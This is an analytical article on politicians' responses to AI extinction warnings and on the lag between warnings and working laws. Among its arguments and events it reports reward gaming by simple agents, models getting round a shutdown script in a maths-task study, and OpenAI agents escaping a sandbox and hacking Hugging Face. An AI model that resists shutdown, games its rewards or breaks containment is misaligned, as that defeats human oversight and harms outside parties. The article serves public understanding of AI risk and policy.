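# How politicians have responded to AI risk, and whether lawmaking can keep pace with AI

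## The risk argument and the path from a warning to a law

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to direct its own future. Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners regard it as a near-term danger. Others think the risk is remote or the case for it is badly argued. The dispute has now reached legislatures. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that growing numbers of US lawmakers called for new rules in September 2026, after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned of extinction. To act on such a warning, a legislature has to pass a law, and officials then have to write detailed rules and enforce them. This usually takes years, while AI systems change within months. Writers on technology law call this mismatch the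 pacing problem.

### The argument as politicians hear it

On 26 January 2026 Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, put the case to Canadian MPs on the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026). He had five minutes for his opening statement. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people.
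2. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its developers intended.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals may resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. The harm could be irreversible.

Step 1 rests mostly on what the companies say. Tessari L'Allié told the MPs that the leading laboratories advertise the aim on their websites, and that their chief executives think smarter-than-human AI is possible in two to five years. AI that surpasses people across most cognitive work is usually called superintelligence. Some versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, so that the last stage of development goes very fast. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to Irving John Good, who published it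 in 1965.

Step 2 concerns training. Developers often reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and the system can earn the reward without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument as a whole but describes small cases of this. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests once keys were plentiful.

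The reasoning behind step 3 is called instrumental convergence. A system cannot finish a task if it is switched off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as are money and computing power. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and it implies no malice or feeling. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains, found this route from misaligned goals to extinction in the arguments of 12 speakers. Four speakers relied only on the gap in intelligence, arguing that people cannot control or negotiate with something that can predict and exploit them.

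Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing also describes a passive route to this, which can occur without the system resisting: people hand over decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or misplaced trust, until the decisions are too fast or too opaque to check.

For step 4, Tessari L'Allié compared smarter-than-human AI to a nuclear meltdown, from which the world eventually recovers. With AI, he said, "we may not get a second chance". This step matters most to lawmakers because much safety law is written after an accident, and if step 4 is right, they may not have the chance to learn from one.

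### The main replies

Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI system reach many goals, but he denies that the system will therefore pursue power, let alone pursue it regardless of the harm. He writes that money would help him reach many of his own goals, yet he does not rob banks, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To argue from the usefulness of power to human extinction, an advocate has to show that future systems will care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to reach their goals. He thinks the examples with keys and tomatoes fall far short of showing this, since language models understand instructions much better than those simple agents did. He gave one model, GPT-4o, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research.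 The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The chat with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a model that can state the right reasons in conversation may still act differently during a long task that nobody is monitoring. His logical point is stronger. The argument depends on a premise about what future systems will value, and nobody has established either that premise or its opposite.

Experiments help only a little. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers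 at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. Some of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about instructions, and nothing harmful depended on the outcome of the maths task.

A wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong reason to expect its laboratory result to hold in real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute,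 which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the review's modest verdict deserves some extra weight.

A more popular reply is that people would not build a dangerous system, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued, or would turn it off, as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in 2016. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that an off switch would work, since a true superintelligence could persuade people, earn money and find resources without human help. They agree that earlier human choices can matter a great deal. A law that restricts such systems or requires tests of them would be one of those choices, if it is in force before the system exists.

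Experts also disagree about how soon AI might surpass humans. Answering for the British government on 3 February 2026, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 42% agreed that AI that outdoes the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least roughly a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so the survey is better for showing how these opinions relate to each other than for estimating how many experts hold them.

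The reply elected politicians give most readily is that present harms should come first. At the Canadian hearing, an MP, Mr Barrett, asked Tessari L'Allié for specific evidence of the risk, turned to chatbots that had encouraged suicide and to sexual deepfakes of children, and ended by saying that "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges". Critics outside parliament go further, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real, and even if public attention is not limited, a legislature's time is.

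None of the replies settles what to do in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, favours acting. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, he said the sceptics might be right but he would still rather take precautions, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Someone who thinks step 4 is unlikely, or who considers slower innovation a serious harm, can weigh the same evidence and decide to wait.

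### What "AI risk" can mean

A politician who promises to tackle "AI risk" may have something quite different in mind.

| Kind of risk | How the harm comes about | Typical legal response |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | People lose control of a very capable system, or someone uses AI to cause a disaster on that scale | Tests, limits or bans before developers build or release the most capable models |
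| Misuse | A person uses AI for fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks or weapons | Criminal offences, takedown duties, safeguards in the model |
| Job loss | Employers replace workers with systems that work as intended | Retraining, income support, labour law |
| Discrimination | A system treats some groups worse, often because of biased training data | Audits and equality law |
| National-security risk | A hostile state or group gains a capability, or a country comes to depend on foreign suppliers | Export controls, protected infrastructure, domestic data centres |

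These kinds of risk overlap. People who misuse AI to design a pathogen could in principle kill on an existential scale without any AI system going rogue, and a government may treat loss of control as a matter for its security services. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues group the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

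Politicians often mix different kinds of AI risk in debate. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked about the labour-market risks of superintelligent AI, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, turned in her reply to research on the limits of human control, according to Parallel Parliament. An MP quoted by Westminster Brief defined AI safety as the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people, and included autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats and escape from human control in that definition. Sanders's speech covered extinction, jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

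A broad list of risks helps to gather allies, since legislators who care about jobs and those who fear extinction can support the same speech. It helps less with drafting laws, because a measure that addresses one risk may not address another. For example, a ban on deepfakes does nothing about step 3, and a limit on training the largest models doesn't fix a biased hiring tool.

### From a bill to an enforceable duty

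The details differ between countries, but most laws pass through these stages:

1. Introduction. A legislator or the government files the text of a bill. In the EU the European Commission normally has to propose it.
2. Committee. A smaller group of members may hear witnesses, amend the text and decide whether to send it on. In the US Congress most bills go no further.
3. Floor votes. The full chamber votes, and where two chambers share the power both have to agree on the same text.
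4. Signature. A US president or state governor can sign the bill or veto it. In Britain royal assent is a formality, and the EU has no equivalent of the presidential veto.
5. Effective date. The law starts to apply, sometimes in parts and sometimes long after signature.
6. Delegated rules. An executive body or regulator writes binding detail under powers that the legislature has given it.
7. Enforcement. Officials investigate and impose penalties, and courts hear the challenges.

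A veto point is any stage at which one person or body can stop a bill. A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a hearing, as surely as a president can by refusing to sign it, and with much less publicity. Because supporters have to get a bill past every veto point, opponents only need to stop it at one.

Most proposals are still at an early stage, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Each went to a committee, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so Sanders plans to start again in January.

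### Three lags

Three delays separate a problem from a working law. The recognition lag is the time from when the problem appears to when politicians acknowledge it. The decision lag lasts from then until a law is enacted, and the implementation lag lasts from enactment until the law's duties can be enforced.

In a hypothetical country, an AI system copies itself out of a test environment for the first time on 1 March 2027. A parliamentary committee acknowledges the problem in a report on 1 March 2028, after a recognition lag of 12 months. Ministers draft a bill, both chambers amend it, and the president signs it on 1 September 2029, after a decision lag of 18 months. The act takes effect six months later, but its central duty is to test models "in accordance with rules", and the regulator has not yet hired the people who will write those rules. Companies have to comply from 1 September 2031,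 after an implementation lag of 24 months. The whole process takes four and a half years. If the developer releases a new model every six months, the duty first applies to the ninth model after the one that caused the alarm.

A short lag in recognising a problem can be followed by a long lag in legislating. Britain's government was quick to recognise the risks of AI, signing a declaration in November 2023 that named "unintended issues of control" among them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had appeared by the time the House of Lords Library prepared its briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026.

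Lawmakers can also decide whether companies must wait for the rules. Companies usually carry on as before while officials write them. Under the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, development of the systems it covers would stop until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, so a slow department would delay developers. The bill would still have to pass before any of this took effect, so the decision lag would remain.

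### Who can do what about a warning

A legislator can question ministers, call witnesses, introduce a bill and vote, but cannot make law alone. They can, however, quickly shorten the recognition lag by putting the problem on the record.

A head of government can act faster. In 2023 Britain's government convened a summit on AI safety and launched an institute to test AI systems, now the AI Security Institute, without an act of parliament. Baroness Lloyd described the institute's task as building an evidence base on the risks, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the United States, a president can direct federal agencies by executive order and can also use an order to rule measures out. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 excludes mandatory licensing of new models before release. An executive acting alone usually cannot create new offences or bind private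 companies beyond what existing statutes allow.

A regulator can act sooner still where it already has the power. Tessari L'Allié told the Canadian committee that more money for existing regulators could protect people faster than new legislation, and possibly better. That argument is persuasive for scams, unsafe products or discrimination, but less so for loss of control. British regulators, for example, apply a framework that covers the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a medical regulator can act on a faulty diagnostic tool. But the danger in step 3 could arise while a developer is still training or testing a model, before any hospital or bank uses it.

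## How warnings about AI reach politicians

Few politicians can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they rely on witnesses, letter writers, campaigners, voters, and occasionally an employee who has quit an AI company. An incident can also force them to consider the subject. Politicians usually have very little time to decide how far to trust each source, and the length of the recognition lag depends partly on what they decide.

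### Witnesses at public hearings

Witnesses at a hearing make claims in public and under their own names, and lawmakers can ask them awkward questions. Some legislatures can also compel people to attend. New York City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the office of the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin asked the companies to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance.

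The value of a hearing depends on whom the members invite. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and picked out three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies should lead it because their systems will carry American values.

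She also argues that senators dropped the companies' caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's conclusion that industry framed the debate is plausible but goes further than her evidence. She writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She labels eight of them only as technology industry, and another three as industry combined with academia or ethics research. One of those three is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Shared language also doesn't show who influenced whom. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was already out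 of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image, but Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third.

Her quotations do show that a politician can accept a warning and still see no way to act on it. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of the pause that experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

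### Open letters

The pause that Blumenthal had in mind was proposed in a March 2023 open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both signed it. The statement did not request a particular law, so it was easy to sign but gave legislators no specific proposal to vote on.

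In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). They urged the US government to set up international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. Amodei supported this call too, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports.

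Such a letter shows a politician that many well-informed people are worried, including some whose companies would have to slow down. This is useful evidence that the concern is sincere, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the signatories may have read the same papers and talked to each other, so their judgements can't be counted as independent. A letter also gives legislators no chance to question the people who signed it. And the employees wanted an agreement between countries, which no member of Congress can deliver alone.

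### Emails and private briefings

Politicians can ask basic questions in a private briefing without looking ignorant in public. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats met behind closed doors on 15 September 2026 to discuss AI, and that Bernie Sanders had arranged for experts to brief senators the next day. Two field experiments on American state legislators give some idea of what such contact can achieve, although neither dealt with extinction.

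For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank. The emails also differed in theme, with some stressing economic and geopolitical competition and others ethics.

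Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. In their summary for a London School of Economics blog, they give 30% for stories, which narrows the gap. The ethical theme worked as well as the economic one.

"Engagement" here meant clicking on a link to the story or fact sheet, registering for a webinar on AI, or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, 134 would have done so after reading a story. The experiment therefore shows what gets an office to engage, but leaves open whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. It also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer legislators had a view on AI that could make them less receptive to an email.

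Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, as did those in well-staffed, professional legislatures. The legislatures with the fewest staff to study AI are therefore also harder to reach.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied a state legislature where a staff member of the Veterans Caucus gave legislators one-to-one briefings on randomly selected bills about veterans. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor the bills covered in the briefings. When the staff member explained a drafting flaw in one bill, legislators who heard that briefing became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. So they were responding to what they learned, and not just to the attention.

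The briefings turned legislators who already leaned towards a bill into supporters, but did not convince those who were unlikely to support it. The effect was largest when the briefer and the legislator were similar. Veterans' bills seldom face rich opponents, and the briefer was a legislative staff member presenting nonpartisan research, so 60% is a poor forecast for a campaigner's briefing on superintelligence. The pattern of who was persuaded may carry over better than the number, so a campaigner can probably turn quiet sympathisers into public supporters more easily than win over a sceptic.

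Campaigners' own counts of the politicians they have briefed are hard to interpret. The campaign group ControlAI reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, which is good evidence of access. But politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more receptive than those who decline, and without a randomly chosen comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have supported the campaign anyway.

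Unlike campaigners, AI companies can tell politicians in private meetings about systems the public has not seen. The Los Angeles Times reports that in June 2026, after Anthropic had told the Trump administration about its most powerful model, Mythos, the president ordered a framework for some government oversight of how companies release the most advanced systems. Officials worried that someone could use the model to attack government computers, a danger that security agencies already understand. The episode also shows a weakness of private warnings, because the framework's details remained classified and outsiders could not check whether the government had drawn sensible conclusions.

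Briefings can also fail because lawmakers and their staff lack time for them. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the senior Democrat on a House committee who supported a new select committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn about the subject in depth when the new panel could do it for them. The same member said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

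### Voters and campaign groups

Politicians have a more direct reason to listen to the people who elect them. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But it is hard to tell from such a poll what voters want done, or whether they would change their vote over it.

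Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied whether public concern about AI influences Congress. He compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from members of the public with messages about AI from the 115th and 116th Congresses, which sat from 2017 to early 2021, and used time-series models to see whose attention shifted first. Public attention shifted before congressional attention only when people were discussing the economic side of AI, and not when they were discussing ethics. This doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress, since both may react to the same news at different speeds, but it suggests that members of Congress respond to some public concerns about AI more than others.

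The November 2026 elections loosely fit that suggestion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The exit poll combines AI with data centers, and someone who dislikes a data center because of its electricity use may have no opinion about superintelligence. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' backlash. He wants strong AI laws, so he had little reason to understate AI's role.

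Campaign groups try to turn this unease into specific demands, but they disagree on what to ask for. In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asks for mandatory audits of frontier developers, which would let development continue. Members of Congress who want to respond to public concern can therefore choose the milder request.

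The campaigns have at least brought together people who agree on little else. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This range of support makes the warnings more credible, because a politician can't easily dismiss a concern as the other party's cause when allies share it.

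### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms would rather such warnings did not reach politicians at all. They also argue that the warnings benefit AI companies by advertising how powerful their products may become and by steering lawmakers towards future systems and away from those already on sale. Leach makes the related argument that speculative claims at the Senate hearings allowed AI's present harms to go largely unconsidered. Most of her examples, however, are promises of future benefits, so they are better evidence that optimism distracts senators than that fear does.

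In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe regardless of which headlines they saw.

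This is strong evidence against the claim that the public can only hold one fear at a time. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because legislators, unlike survey participants, have to choose which concerns to spend their limited time on. A proper test would compare how much time legislators spend on present harms, and how many bills on those harms move forward, before and after a surge in warnings about extinction.

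The available cases suggest that lawmakers can consider both future risks and present harms from AI. The Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify about general rules for AI later held hearings on journalism and on election deepfakes. New York City Council discussed rogue AI systems alongside a proposal to let people harmed by AI sue its developers. Neither body seems to have forgotten present harms, though these cases don't rule out that attention to future risks displaced some other hearing.

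### An insider resigns: Jacob Coxon

Employees who resign from AI companies and warn about AI have a strong claim to attention, because they know the company from the inside and make a sacrifice by speaking out. In September 2026, one former employee's warning reached more people, and more members of Congress, than most letters or hearings do.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He considered switching to safety work there, but decided that even that work would make him complicit in the AI race.

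On Tuesday 8 September, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation in a thread on X. He wrote that AI's developers believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives express fear in private but make their public statements sound sensible. He also suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He based his warning on what his colleagues believe, not on a new experiment or a leaked document. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces most of the thread.

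Coxon's warning was still credible for several reasons. He gave up his equity in Anthropic after only four months, while the company was preparing to go public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human interests, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he added that current models pose relatively little risk. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Hubinger and Marks both still worked at Anthropic. The company did not deny the danger either, and its spokesperson spoke of "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" in a statement printed in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*.

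Politicians responded on Wednesday 9 September. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said on a television talk show that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called it "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, which would require developers to build an off switch. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that Greg Casar called for hearings and for his own proposed ban on superintelligence. The House was in recess that week, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

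On Thursday 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that people's fears about AI had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". By then the tweet had more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). Michael thought the free market and cooperation between companies and government could reduce the harms. He was not neutral, because he had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, and after those talks collapsed the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. But Coxon, who wrote the tweet, had just left Anthropic and was attacking it too, so the Pentagon's quarrel with the company is no reason to assume that Michael was insincere about the risk.

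Solender reported that by Friday 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a new committee. But the House had only four days left in session before the election, and Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor was about data centers. The senior Democrat who disliked extreme predictions said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and many other Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027.

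The leaders explained themselves the following week. On Tuesday 15 September, Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he did not see a solution ready for a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

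Coxon's warning cut the time it took dozens of ordinary members to recognize the problem to a day or two. Those who control the legislative timetable had heard the same warning but either disagreed with it or had other priorities. An insider has little more to offer them after the first announcement. Four weeks later, Coxon repeated his case to New York City Council and told its members that the off switch they were considering would not be enough without a slowdown in frontier AI development. In early December, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should include.

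### Incidents: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a group of its AI agents had broken out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This incident bears more directly on loss of control than anything in Coxon's thread, because it was a real event that investigators could study without relying on anyone's opinion.

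The attack seems to have had less immediate political effect, though. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over it about two months later, in the week of Coxon's resignation. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) describes the investigation as a formal inquiry demanding details. OpenAI had acted sooner, halting the training of its latest models for two weeks in August.

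The delay was probably because the victim was a technology company, the story was hard to follow, and few voters could have noticed any effect on their own lives. Coxon gave them a person to listen to and a sentence that anyone could understand. The attack still mattered to the September episode because it had helped turn him against the industry. He called it a "warning shot" that had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. It was also part of the context in which lawmakers read his thread.

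Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said in an Associated Press story that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people were already being hurt or could see the danger approaching, and there was still time to limit the damage. Some AI accidents may unfold the same way, but an irreversible loss of control would not.

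## What legislators believe about AI risk

How politicians respond to a warning like Coxon's depends partly on what they already believe about AI, and the available data on those beliefs are poor. Two academic surveys cover American officials below the federal level, but the latest answers are from June 2023. For Congress, the broadest source is an informal exercise in which one AI model collected members' public statements and another scored them. Committee meetings show members' reasons more clearly.

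### Local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit survey organisation, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so they allow a rough comparison of officials' views before and after its release, although the second survey used a new sample.

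The officials predicted how AI would affect their communities and the country between 2025 and 2050. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 56% a higher probability of war between great powers, while 62% expected more innovation. But the 17 effects they could be asked about did not include extinction or loss of control. On the closest policy question, 72% agreed that the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", which could reflect concern about biased hiring tools as easily as concern about superintelligence.

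Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, so the larger increase among Republicans may be partly due to chance.

Officials became keener on regulation, perhaps because ChatGPT made the subject feel less remote, but their expectations about specific effects, such as job losses or surveillance, hardly changed. However, they became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100, with negative answers rising from 35% to 55%.

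Just over half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. That finding is probably still relevant, but the other figures are more than three years old and are weak evidence about the views of politicians who have since heard of the Hugging Face attack. Hatz and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to state or federal policymakers.

### State legislators and party divisions

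Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, followed up the email experiment on state legislators with a questionnaire. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The Democratic percentages below are based on only about 43 people.

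| Legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
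| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |

The parties agreed about risk in general, and 65% of all respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties disagreed about how strict the rules should be, and about policing and defence, where they already had opposing views.

To see how such disagreements develop, Jacobson and colleagues studied the votes, testimony and debates behind four measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

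- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican bill dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias or called it theoretical, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule opening the software to public inspection. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The trade body for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, was central to drafting it.
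- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell job candidates, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. In 2021 an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it or sought sweeping exemptions, and no academics appeared.
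- **Colorado, 2022.** A bill restricting facial recognition in schools and law enforcement won more Republican support, although its rules were stricter. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills win support from both parties when they address a problem that seems new, such as software nobody can inspect, and when the remedy is light. Testimony from academics can also help. Bills become partisan when supporters tie AI to an existing dispute, especially over racial justice, or when the bills place more demands on businesses. Sponsors can therefore improve a bill's chances by choosing which policy area to present it in, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping".

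This account is plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the causes. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and remedy, so any of these could explain the second bill's broader support. The researchers also studied only measures that passed, and partisanship may affect failed bills differently.

If they are right, Democrats and Republicans could both fear existential risk from AI and still disagree about the law. Loss of control is a fairly new problem that isn't associated with either party, which should make it easier to agree about the danger. Agreeing on remedies could be harder, because the proposals include licences, bans and limits on training, which are much stricter than requiring employers to tell job candidates about software.

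### Surveys from 2026

More recent surveys don't fill the gap. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. Most also expected systems resembling human-level AI within a few years, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

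The respondents had experience of government, but only 17% of them, or about 19 people, had worked in or for Congress, including as staff or as employees of its support agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The survey gives some reason to think that security officials are worried, but it is a poor guide to how many legislators are.

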